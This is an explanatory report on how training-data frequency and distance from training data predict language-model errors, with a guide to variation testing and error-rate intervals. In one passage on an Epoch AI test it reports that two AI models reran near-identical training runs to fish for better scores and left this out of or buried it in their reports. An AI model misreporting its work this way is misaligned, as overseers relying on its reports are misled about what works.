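Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested whether models do better at arithmetic with numbers that appear more often in their training data. They had GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model with a public training corpus, multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50. Its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher with 24 than with 23, which is less common in the corpus. When the prompt included a few worked examples, accuracy was 71 to 78 points higher for the most frequent tenth of numbers than for the least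 frequent tenth, though even the rare numbers occurred millions of times. For addition, which GPT-J did much better, the gap was only 15 to 17 points.

Some of that gap may have nothing to do with frequency, because common numbers like 2 and 10 are also easy to multiply by. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem for factual questions in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*. They counted the documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000. People who had the relevant text in front of them did best on the rare questions, so those questions were not simply harder.

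The researchers then tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes a model to answer better. They chose questions from a trivia set, deleted every relevant document from a training corpus, and trained a new model on what was left. The new model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both models did badly on questions that had few. The percentages come from models that are now several years old, and a current model will probably know far more rare facts. They also apply only to answers from memory. When a model has a search tool that finds a relevant document, the number of relevant documents in its training data matters much less.

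It was important to count the documents that mentioned the subject and the answer together, because when there were few of them, counts of either one alone no longer correlated with accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues also found that the joint count predicted their models' accuracy better than either separate count or the number of views of the relevant Wikipedia page. A user checking an answer doesn't have the correct one to count, so the best available substitute is to count how often the subject appears together with the model's answer.

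In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested saved copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on 1,197 facts in twelve languages. In English, the model knew about 80% of the facts after 209 billion tokens and gained little from the next 1.5 trillion. By the end, the correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the chance that the model recalled it was 0.93. This correlation describes how recall rises on average, and frequency was a much weaker guide to individual facts. Predictions from a simple frequency cutoff were right for 60% to 84% of facts, depending on the language. In English they were right for 82%, and always predicting that the model would recall the fact would have done nearly as well.

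In Catalan, the model recalled 384 facts that fell below the cutoff. It had probably learned many of them from English text, so searching the training data only in the language of the question can understate what a model can recall.

Models also lose facts during training. Gottesman and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter model every 20,000 training steps. Between tests, it lost 5.2% of the facts that had come up more than 1,000 times and gained 8% of those that had come up ten times or fewer. It learned the largest share of facts in the last stretch of training, unlike OLMo, which plateaued early. This may be because the questions were about more obscure things and the model was much smaller. How the text words a fact also seems to matter. Among facts that came up often, the model was more likely to recall those whose documents named both the subject and the answer instead of writing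 "he" or "the team".

The pattern for single facts seems to hold for whole corpora too. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on different corpora and compared each corpus's word frequencies with those of standard tests. For their largest models, a closer match went with a higher score on all eight tests they compared. Every corpus contained practically all the words in the tests, so the scores depended on how much of each kind of text a corpus contained. Knowing that a corpus includes legal text is therefore of little use without knowing how much.

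### Counts as a warning of wrong answers

Users need a way to tell which answers are likely to be wrong, not just a trend. Zhang and colleagues tested whether phrase counts can provide one. They indexed the 1.3 trillion tokens of training data for the RedPajama-INCITE models, leaving out a small set of books for copyright reasons, and had the models answer three sets of questions. TriviaQA and NQ-Open test recall of facts. CoQA supplies a passage, and the answer is usually a few words copied from it. They counted an answer as wrong if it did not exactly match an accepted one, though a more lenient standard gave similar overall results.

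On the two sets that require answers from memory, counts of the phrases in the question separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. On CoQA the counts didn't help, which makes sense because the passage supplies the facts. The average probability the model gave to the tokens of its own answer did better on all three sets.

The researchers then trained small classifiers to spot wrong answers, first from token probabilities alone and then with counts added. Half the answers in each set were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. These are the results for a decision tree with three levels:

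| Question set | Token probabilities alone | With counts added |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |

The gain on NQ-Open should be discounted for several reasons. A single cutoff on token probability scored 64.2% there, better than the tree, so the gain over the best use of probabilities was 8.5 points. The richer classifier also used the probability the model assigned to the question, so the counts may not account for the whole gain. The results varied a lot between runs, and the reported averages for this set are all multiples of 1/165, which is what five test sets of 33 questions would produce. Some of the gain also seems to come from answers that consisted only of "Q:", the marker that introduces a question, and anyone reading the output would have spotted those without an index.

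Among less frequent answers, which tended to be names of real things, those more common in the training data were more often right. But the most frequent answers of all were often wrong, and these "Q:" answers help explain why. A string like "Q:" appears in many documents on all kinds of subjects, so its count doesn't indicate whether it answers a particular question. A model that hasn't learned the answer may output such common text instead. It could also give a common answer that looks sensible, such as a famous city when asked for an obscure person's birthplace.

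CoQA was the exception, because frequent answers there were more likely to be marked correct. This may be because copying a common phrase from the passage is more likely to produce an exact match, and the link was noticeably weaker when answers were graded more leniently.

Phrase counts might do better than this study suggests. Zhang and colleagues used models that are small by current standards, and they counted the question's phrases and the answer's phrases separately, although the work on rare facts had found it more informative to count how often the two occur together. But on the available evidence, someone who can see token probabilities should use those first, and treat a low count as a reason for extra care with a factual answer.

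### Facts and procedures

Counting how often relevant text appears in the training data is useful for questions like "Where was Dante born?", because a model can only know the answer if its training data indicated it. Counts are less useful for addition, because a model that has learned to add can add two numbers that never appeared together in its training data.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for this difference in the training data of two models from the company Cohere, with seven and 35 billion parameters. They wanted to know how much each document contributed to an answer. The direct way to find out is to remove the document, train the model again and see what changes, which is far too expensive to do for millions of documents. An influence function estimates the effect instead:

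influence of document x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ).

Here θ is the model's weights, f is the log-probability the model gives to its answer, L is its training loss on the document, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss. From right to left, the formula takes the direction in which training on the document would move the weights, adjusts for how strongly the rest of the training data constrains them, and converts the resulting shift into a change in the answer's log-probability.

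The team ranked five million documents in this way for 40 factual questions and 40 simple math questions per model. They then searched the 500 most influential documents for the answers:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in a top document | Math questions with the answer in top documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

For 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found answers to individual steps in the training data, but in documents that had not ranked highly. The documents that ranked highly for math showed how to do the calculation. Documents that gave the method for finding the slope of a line, in code or formulas, were among the top 100 for 16 of 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with the others too, even when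 the numbers differed.

The five million documents were only a sample of the training data, so the models might have relied on answers in documents outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely for such simple arithmetic. They also ignored fine-tuning data and studied only math that the models got right at least 80% of the time.

That last condition may explain why their findings seem to conflict with GPT-J's trouble with the number 23. GPT-J got only about 40% of its multiplications right. A model that has only partly learned a procedure may still depend on having seen the particular numbers, and may depend less on that as it learns the procedure better. GPT-J's much smaller gap for addition fits this explanation.

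Counting similar examples in the training data can mislead when a model has learned the method. In *MathaMAGICal*, a small experiment from November 2026, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues trained a model from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. The arithmetic included problems that multiply first and then add, but none that add first and then multiply. The model solved all 200 test problems of the missing kind. Someone who searched the training data for such problems would have found none and might have concluded that the model could not solve them.

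The team also tested which material the model had needed. They restarted training from the point where it was just beginning to learn the skill, each time removing one type of material. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of text at random. Removing isolated facts such as "88 × 2 = 176" lowered the score to 126, while removing descriptions in words or code made little difference. The worked examples had the same layout as the test, so the model may have needed them partly for the format.

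Tracing the skill to individual passages was much less successful. Lee and colleagues scored each passage by its estimated effect on the model's errors, then removed passages and retrained to check the scores. The scores predicted the results well over short stretches of training, but did little better than chance over a full run. When the team repeated training with a different random seed, the ranking of passages was almost entirely different. So the individual documents that teach a model to multiply may vary from one training run to the next, though it can still be possible to identify the kind of document responsible.

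If answering a question requires a procedure, searching the corpus for worked examples of the method in a similar format is better than searching for the question's particular numbers or names. Finding many examples is encouraging, but it does not show that the model learned the method correctly or how widely the model can apply it.

### When the training data is secret

Users of Claude, Gemini or GPT cannot run any of these searches. The providers could, since OLMoTrace works for any model if the person running it has the full training data, but users have to rely on less direct evidence.

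Most developers publish a cutoff date, after which they collected little or no pretraining text. The date is useful mainly for identifying events that the training data can't cover. For example, a model without a search tool can only guess at the details of a court ruling issued after its last training data. The model may also lack information about earlier rulings. People keep writing about an event for years, so the months just before the cutoff are likely to be thinly covered, and an obscure ruling from any year may be missing.

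Published descriptions of training data are usually broad. In 2026, documentation for leading closed models typically lists categories such as public web pages, licensed data, material from contractors, some user data and synthetic text, without saying how much there is of each. Documentation for many models with downloadable weights is no more detailed. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required providers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, including major public datasets and the web domains they scraped most. Providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. A California law in force since January 2026 also requires a general description of training datasets. These summaries can show that a type of source was included, but not how often a particular fact appeared.

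A public corpus can stand in for undisclosed training data when estimating how common a fact was. Kandpal and colleagues compared five public corpora and found that they largely agreed on which trivia facts were common or rare, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. To study GPT-3, whose data OpenAI had not released, they took counts from a public collection of web pages and scaled them up. A closed model's training data, if it is largely web text, probably has a similar order of common and rare facts. The public corpus is less reliable for subjects where the developer may have bought or generated data, and it doesn't cover post-training data. Wikipedia page views are easier to obtain but give a rougher ranking.

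Another approach, membership inference, uses a model's behavior to judge whether a particular text was in its training data. Unusually high token probabilities suggest that it was, but stock phrases also produce high probabilities, and many providers don't show these probabilities to users. A stronger test is to give the model the start of a long, unusual passage and check whether it continues word for word. If it does so without a search tool, the passage was almost certainly in its training data, but a failure doesn't rule that out, because the model may not have memorized the passage. Either result concerns only one document, which may not be enough for the model to learn a fact. BLOOM answered only about a quarter of questions correctly when around ten training documents covered the relevant fact.

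| Evidence about a closed model | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff date | That the model did not learn later events from its training text | Whether it learned any particular earlier fact |
| Published description | That the developer used certain kinds of source | How much of each, and how often a fact appeared |
| Counts in a public corpus | Which facts are probably common or rare in the training data | The actual counts, and anything from private sources or post-training |
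| Word-for-word continuation of a rare passage | That the model saw the passage | Whether it can use what the passage contains |
| Membership inference from token probabilities | That the model may have seen a text | Whether the text was merely easy to predict |

Asking the model is no substitute for finding out what it was trained on, because it can be wrong about its training data as easily as about anything else.

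For a closed model, public corpora are probably most useful for choosing what to test. For example, someone who plans to ask about thousands of companies can count how often each name appears in a public corpus, then check more of the answers about the rarest names, where errors are most likely.

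## How performance changes away from the training data

Researchers have to run experiments to measure how much worse a model does as inputs move away from its training data, because knowing what the data contains is not enough to predict the drop. These experiments are easiest to interpret when the researchers created the training data themselves.

### Small models with known training data

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained language models from scratch on puzzles about strings of letters. The puzzles use two kinds of operation. A rotation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. A shift moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. Most puzzles require two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate string before the final one. Researchers call such written steps a chain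 of thought.

| Change | Training data | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Certain pairs of operations | The same pairs | 100% exactly right |
| New combination | Three of the four possible pairs | The fourth pair | 0.01% |
| New operation | Two rotations | A rotation and a shift, or two shifts | 0% |
| Text length | Strings of four letters | Three or five letters | Failure, with letters added or dropped to make four |
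| Number of steps | Puzzles with one number of steps | Another number of steps | Failure |
| Format | Clean puzzles | Puzzles with a stray, missing or altered token | Worse with more noise, and worst for stray tokens |

The most surprising failure is on new combinations of familiar steps, the mildest change from the training data. One model had practiced shifts both as a first step and as a second step, but it almost never got the whole answer right when it had to do two shifts in a row. On a measure of partial overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1, new combinations scored 0.69 and entirely new operations scored 0.29, so the outputs got worse as tasks moved further from the training data.

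The written steps were a poor guide to whether the answer was right. On two shifts in a row, the steps were always correct but the final answers almost never were. When a model that had only learned to rotate and then shift had to shift and then rotate, its steps were all wrong but its answers were all correct, because the order of these two operations doesn't affect the result. Someone who checked only the answers would have thought it could follow the new instructions.

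The models quickly learned to handle examples of the missing kind when these made up about 0.015% of the data in a further round of training. A large model's training data may well contain that small a share of almost any kind of example, which is one reason it is hard to say what lies outside the data.

Zhao and colleagues also give an upper limit on the error rate. With probability at least 1 − δ,

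error rate in use ≤ error rate on n training-type examples + 2Δ + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n ).

For a trained model, this holds only if the n examples are ones it did not learn from, since it may have memorized the others. Δ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of inputs. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a model gets 1% of a very large sample wrong and Δ is 0.1, it will get at most about 21% wrong in use. Once Δ reaches 0.5, the limit is at least 100% and therefore uninformative. The formula gives a guarantee close to the training data, but it cannot predict failure far from it. For example, additions that never appeared in training are at the maximum distance, even if the model adds perfectly.

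Model size doesn't seem to explain the failures. The pattern was similar from 62,000 to 3 billion parameters, and when the team fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B on the puzzles. The narrow training probably matters more. A model that sees only three pairs of operations can learn a fixed routine for each, so the training does little to favor a general way of combining steps. By contrast, the small model that Lee and colleagues trained on web text and varied arithmetic solved every problem of one kind that was missing from its training data. The letter puzzles are therefore better evidence about a model fine-tuned on a few narrow tasks than about a general assistant, to which a user would explain the operations in words.

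### Changing the numbers in a simple problem

When a commercial model's training data is secret, researchers can't measure how far an input is from it. But they can change a problem in ways that shouldn't affect the correct answer and see whether the model's answer changes.

In *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4 how many sisters Alice's brother has, given how many brothers and sisters Alice has. The answer is Alice's sisters plus Alice herself. The researchers wrote four versions with different small numbers and gave GPT-4 each version 60 times. GPT-4 averaged 48% correct across all versions and several phrasings of the instructions, but it was right almost every time on one version and almost never on another.

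To test whether GPT-4 failed because it could not handle family relationships or small sums, the team asked easier questions about the same family, such as how many siblings Alice has or how many girls there are. On these, the large swings mostly disappeared, even for models that had scored close to zero on the original question. The models could do each part of the task, but whether they combined the parts correctly depended on the numbers.

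Later models that reason at length before answering did better on average, but many still varied widely between versions. Their scores on a standard set of competition math problems did not predict how they would do on a version of the Alice problem about friends:

| Model | Competition math (MATH-500) | Alice problem with friends |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 58.8% |
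| o1-mini | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 32B | 94.3% | 0.3% |

Training a model on the exact problem can hide the weakness. Nezhurina and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice question, and its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions, but it still failed on a closely related question that featured both Alice and Bob. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed the same pattern, and the researchers suspect that the published question had leaked into its training data. The fine-tuning result shows that leakage could produce this pattern, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out only a month after the question, which left little time for a leak, so something else may have caused it.

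These models date from 2023 to early 2025. Current models are much steadier, although Humanity's First Exam still found late-2026 models that always solved some versions of an easy task but failed another.

Changing the numbers in ordinary school problems has a smaller effect. Barker, Lakha and colleagues (2026), in *Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks*, built a program that rewrites a problem and recalculates its answer. In one problem, Natalia sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May, 72 in total. In the new version, she sells 30 and then a fifth as many, 36 in total. The team tested three models on three sets of problems. GSM8K has longer and more varied wording, while MAWPS and MultiArith are simpler. With new numbers, every model got at least 98% of the MultiArith problems right. These are the results for the other two sets:

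| Model | GSM8K, original | GSM8K, new numbers | MAWPS, original | MAWPS, new numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 81.4% | 74.2% | 94.5% | 98.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 83.0% | 80.6% | 88.4% | 96.6% |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 94.3% | 87.8% | 95.9% | 98.8% |

The MAWPS scores rose because the rewritten set includes only problems that GPT-OSS had solved and that the program could rewrite cleanly. The new numbers are very unlikely to have made the problems easier. The same selection applied to GSM8K, but scores there fell, so the new numbers probably caused errors. Barker and colleagues report drops of 12 to 26 points from a baseline of 100%, but only GPT-OSS had scored 100% on the original versions of these problems. For Gemma 4, the real drop is probably between 7 and 26 points. Some of it may come from rewritten questions that no longer quite make sense, since the team relied mainly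 on automatic checks.

### Longer problems and guessing

*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on a task whose difficulty can be set precisely. Each prompt contains a grammar, a list of rules for building strings of symbols. One rule might turn S into A followed by B, and further rules turn A and B into other symbols until only tokens such as "t43" and "t51" remain. The model has to say whether the rules can produce a given string. The test has 200 randomly generated grammars, each with up to about 500 rules for combining symbols, and strings of up to 50 tokens.

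In spring 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 70.4%, GPT-4.1 mini 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, while three small open models did no better than the 50% expected from guessing. Most models did well on small grammars and short strings. As strings grew, accuracy dropped sharply somewhere between 5 and 15 tokens, depending on the model, and every model was at or near chance on the largest grammars.

Standard methods for this task need work proportional to the number of rules times the cube of the string's length, so a string twice as long takes about eight times the work. But the number of tokens the models wrote before answering peaked early, at about a tenth of what the researchers allowed, and then fell as the strings got longer. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the visible reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. These models often applied the rules step by step on short strings, but on longer ones they increasingly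 guessed from superficial features, such as the string's length. OpenAI hides the full reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but their token counts followed the same pattern, which suggests that they also began to guess.

Every grammar in the test was new, so neither the small ones nor the large ones were in the training data. The models still did well on the small ones. The large ones differed in the number of steps the models had to carry out. Petty and colleagues tried extra training on correct answers with two Gemma 3 models, and it helped neither, whereas a few examples had been enough for the letter puzzles.

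A user can sometimes notice guessing by looking at many answers together. For strings of 50 tokens, GPT-4.1 nano and mini answered yes almost every time. Each answer looks normal on its own, but a long run of identical answers to varied inputs is suspicious. A current model that can run code might avoid the problem by writing a short program to apply the rules, much as GPT-5.4 did with Brainfuck.

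### Proofs that no training text contained

Despite these failures, models can help produce something truly new. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, and independent mathematicians confirmed the next day, using several proof checkers, that every step is valid. No model can have learned this proof from human writing, because nobody had written one. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, as Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*.

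In September, OpenAI had already released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Williams says that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger solution on the same day as the Riemann proof, which overshadowed it.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes another case that is easier to examine, in which an AI proved a weaker relative of the Riemann hypothesis and human experts have since worked through the proof.

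These proofs show that AI can reach correct results that nobody had written down. They don't show how often, since failed projects rarely make the news. The same generation of models falls short on more ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

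### How both results can be true

Much of what went into the new proofs was already in human writing, which contains a great deal of number theory, many proof techniques and plenty of Lean code. The small models also knew the parts of their puzzles and failed only to combine them. Large models may do better because they have practiced an enormous variety of combinations, and so learn skills that they can use separately. People can also help choose what to combine. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is therefore stronger evidence about Claude working with an expert than about Claude alone.

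Another likely reason is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and feedback. On checkable problems, a model learns partly from its own successful attempts, so its training can include methods that no one has written down. On the harder and less widely known versions of the Alice problem, most large reasoning models averaged between 30% and 60%, while the largest conventional models stayed below 20%. But some of those reasoning models had learned only from examples of worked solutions, so reinforcement learning cannot explain the whole gap. It can also narrow the range of ideas a model tries. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), reinforcement learning improved a model's average research idea but not its best one, because the model converged on simple ideas.

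Generating many answers and checking each one can make up for a very low success rate, though not a rate of zero. If a model succeeds once in a thousand independent attempts, it has a 95% chance of producing at least one correct answer in 3,000, and a complete check will identify it. Without such a check, a user who takes the model's first answer will be wrong 99.9% of the time. Taking the most common answer doesn't help either if the model usually makes the same mistake, as Nezhurina and colleagues found on the versions with low accuracy.

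Searching also works for some problems where a program can only measure how good a result is. In the study of research ideas, a system ran each idea as an experiment and built on the best ones. It found a post-training method that scored 69.4%, compared with 48.0% for a standard method, and cut the time for a small pretraining task from 35.9 minutes to 19.7. Each result took no more than ten rounds.

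### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI tested whether language models could invent a post-training method that matched recent human work (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and were asked to beat a strong baseline. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which people had recently published and neither model had seen. In SDPO, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

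Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it slowed training considerably, and at equal training time it achieved 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a good score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report did not mention them. Anyone relying on either report would have thought that the method worked.

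Newer models, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, did better but still fell short of its published result. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of SDPO without naming it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Even with the full text of the paper, Fable 5 did not match the published result. The models therefore had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it.

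This was a single task with only a few models, and the newer ones may have improved for reasons other than knowing about SDPO. But the contrast with the proofs makes sense, because Lean can check definitively whether a proof is correct, whereas a training run is expensive and its score varies by chance. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 did much better on a task with quicker and clearer feedback, which was to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy as fast as possible on one GPU. It found real improvements to the best existing solution.

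### Which differences predict failure

Whether something is new says little about how a model will handle it unless one also knows what is new about it.

| What is new about the input | How well this predicts failure |
|---|---|
| It needs a fact that was rare or missing in training, which phrase counts can help to show | Well, unless the model can look the fact up |
| It takes many more steps than usual | Well, if the model has to carry out every step itself |
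| It needs an operation outside the few that a narrow model has practiced | Well for small models, less so for large ones with instructions and tools |
| It looks like a famous problem but has a different answer | Fairly well, although nothing about it looks unusual |
| It has different numbers but needs the same method | Poorly for short, routine problems, better for wordy ones |
| It asks for a new result that a program can fully check | Poorly, if there is time for many attempts |
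| It asks for a new result that is slow or costly to check | Fairly well, on limited evidence |

The ratings are based on a few studies, many of them on models that are no longer current, so anyone who relies on a model for a particular task should test these differences on that task.

### A small variation test

Suppose a company wants a model to read customers' emails and calculate late fees. The company can run a useful test of the model in an afternoon. A typical email concerns a $2,400 invoice paid 15 days late, with a fee of 0.1% per day, or $36 in total.

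1. Turn the email into a template. Mark everything that can change without changing the method, such as the amount, the number of days, the rate and the customer's name.
2. Calculate the correct answers with a formula in a spreadsheet, after checking that it gives $36 for the original. If the email also says "about two weeks", change that phrase along with the number of days.
3. Create 20 versions with realistic values and run each five times, in a new conversation each time, with the same instructions and tools as in real use. Five correct answers out of five are still compatible with a success rate as low as 55% on that version.
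4. Run the worst versions again, 30 times each, and count only the new runs. The worst of 20 versions will often look bad by chance. With 30 runs, the standard error of the success rate is at most 9 percentage points.
5. If a version still fails, ask for the parts separately, such as the number of days late and then the fee for one day. This shows whether the model fails on a part or on combining them.
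6. Test length separately by putting 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 invoices in one email. Record the accuracy and, if the provider shows it, the number of reasoning tokens. If the number of tokens stops rising while the number of invoices doubles, the model may have started to skip steps.

It is best not to publish the versions, because future models might learn the answers. If accuracy stays steady up to eight invoices but drops at 16, the company could split longer emails before sending them to the model, then rerun the test on them to see whether that solves the problem.

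## Deciding what a set of tests supports

Suppose the company that wants a model to calculate late fees now has several hundred graded answers and needs to decide which of next month's emails the model can handle. A single average error rate could hide a kind of email that the model handles badly, so the company needs a written description of what it tested, with a separate error rate for each kind of email and a list of what the tests leave out.

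### Writing down a tested range

The description starts with the task family. Nine governments and the European Union cooperate on testing through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to define precisely what they are measuring before they begin, to state what they exclude, and to measure each component separately. For example, "late fees" is too vague, but "emails in English in which a customer asks about the late fee on one to eight invoices" is specific enough that two people would usually agree on whether an email belongs to the family.

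The company should next divide the family into kinds of input. A person or a simple program must be able to recognize each kind before seeing the model's answer, so that the company can use the kinds to decide which emails the model gets. The company should also fix the kinds before it looks at the results, or it could put every failure in a kind of its own. If the failures suggest a new kind, the company needs to test it on fresh emails.

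It then draws emails at random from each kind, so that rare kinds make up a larger share of the sample than of the mail. If another model grades the answers, NAAIMES recommends comparing that model's grades with human judgments on a representative sample.

Suppose the company can tolerate errors in at most 2% of emails of any kind, and gets these results:

| Kind of email | Share of mail | Tests | Wrong | Error rate | 95% interval |
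|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One invoice, exact dates | 84% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 0–1.2% |
| Two to eight invoices, exact dates | 10% | 500 | 1 | 0.2% | 0.0–1.1% |
| Vague dates, such as "about two weeks" | 5% | 300 | 24 | 8% | 5.2–11.7% |
| Customer disputes the invoice | 1% | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0–16.8% |

Any statistics program can calculate these intervals. If the true error rate were at the top of an interval, a result this good or better would occur only 2.5% of the time. When a test finds no errors, the top of the interval is slightly higher than the bound for spot checks, because that bound used 5% instead of 2.5%.

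The model clearly fails the 2% standard on vague dates, where even the bottom of the interval is 5.2%, although its average error rate, weighted by share of mail, is only 0.4%. It meets the standard on both kinds of email with exact dates. The company can't tell yet whether it meets the standard on disputed invoices. A perfect score on 20 of those emails is no reason to include them, because it would take 183 tests without an error to bring the top of the interval below 2%.

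Each interval has up to a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so the chance that at least one of the four misses may be as high as 20%. To be 95% confident in all four at once, the company can calculate 98.75% intervals instead. The upper limits for the two kinds with exact dates rise to 1.7% and 1.4%, so both still pass.

The 300 tests of a kind should be 300 different emails. Running 60 emails five times each also produces 300 answers, but gives less evidence about emails the company has not tested. *New Report*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on a fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance on the larger population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because a different choice of questions might have given a different score. In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set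 of difficult science questions, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

The best way to divide a test budget between new questions and repeated runs depends on the task. NIST found that a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two sets of problems, one about small tables of data and one about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table problems, the models' results varied less between repeated runs of a question but more between questions than on the logic problems, so new questions are more useful than repeated runs for a task like that.

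### When one test can count for several environments

If every kind of input needs its own few hundred tests, dividing the inputs carefully soon requires a great many. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) worked out when this is unavoidable. They consider m environments, each with its own known mix of inputs, such as the invoices that reach one branch of a company, and ask how many tests it takes to estimate the error rate in every environment to within a margin ε.

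If m environments are unrelated, a test in one gives no information about the others, so the number of tests needed to estimate every error rate to within ε must grow in proportion to m/ε². Estimating one error rate to within five percentage points takes up to about 400 tests, so ten unrelated environments would take about 4,000. If the total is too small, at least one environment gets too few tests. Looking only for the worst error rate doesn't reduce the number needed, because any environment might be the worst.

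When environments overlap, the same test can count toward several of them. For example, a company might have one branch where 90% of invoices are typed and 10% are handwritten, and another where the proportions are reversed. It tests the model on 50 typed invoices and 50 handwritten ones, and the model misreads 1 typed invoice and 25 handwritten ones. To estimate the error rate at the first branch, the company weights each result by that invoice type's share at the branch divided by its share in the test. Typed invoices get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and handwritten ones 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The estimate is (1.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 25)/100, or 6.8%. With the weights reversed, the estimate for the second branch is 45.2%.

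This works less well the more an environment differs from the test mix. Wu and colleagues measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence,

χ²(p‖q) = sum over all types of input z of (p(z) − q(z))² / q(z),

where p is the mix in the environment and q is the mix in the test. For each branch in the example, it is

(0.9 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0.1 − 0.5)²/0.5 = 0.32 + 0.32 = 0.64.

If one branch received only typed invoices and the other only handwritten ones, it would be

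(1 − 0.5)²/0.5 + (0 − 0.5)²/0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

The chi-squared radius, V, is the divergence of the worst-served environment when the tester has chosen the best possible test mix. An even mix is best in both cases here, so V is 0.64 for the overlapping branches and 1 for the disjoint ones. The number of tests that suffices is proportional to

(1 + V) × ln(m/δ) / ε²,

where δ is the acceptable chance that any of the estimates falls outside the margin. The factor 1 + V is 1.64 with overlap and 2 without it, so for two branches the overlap saves only 18% of the tests.

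The reduction in the number of tests can be much larger with many environments. If 100 branches all receive the same two types of invoice in different proportions, V is never more than 1. The logarithm still grows, but with δ at 5% it rises only from 3.7 for two branches to 7.6 for 100. If m environments are disjoint, 1 + V equals m, and they need as many tests as they would if each were tested separately.

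These savings depend on knowing the mix at each branch, and on typed invoices at one branch being like those at another. If one branch has a supplier with a strange layout, that layout should be its own type. The test mix must also include enough of every type. If a type makes up 20% of a branch's invoices but 0.1% of the tests, each result for it gets a weight of 200, and the estimate may depend on one or two invoices. Wu and colleagues prove that the dependence on V is unavoidable for many natural testing strategies, but not for every possible strategy.

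### When the claim allows no exceptions

Some claims are about every input rather than an average, such as the claim that a model always adds correctly or never reveals a customer's password. Wu and colleagues show that tests alone generally can't establish such claims.

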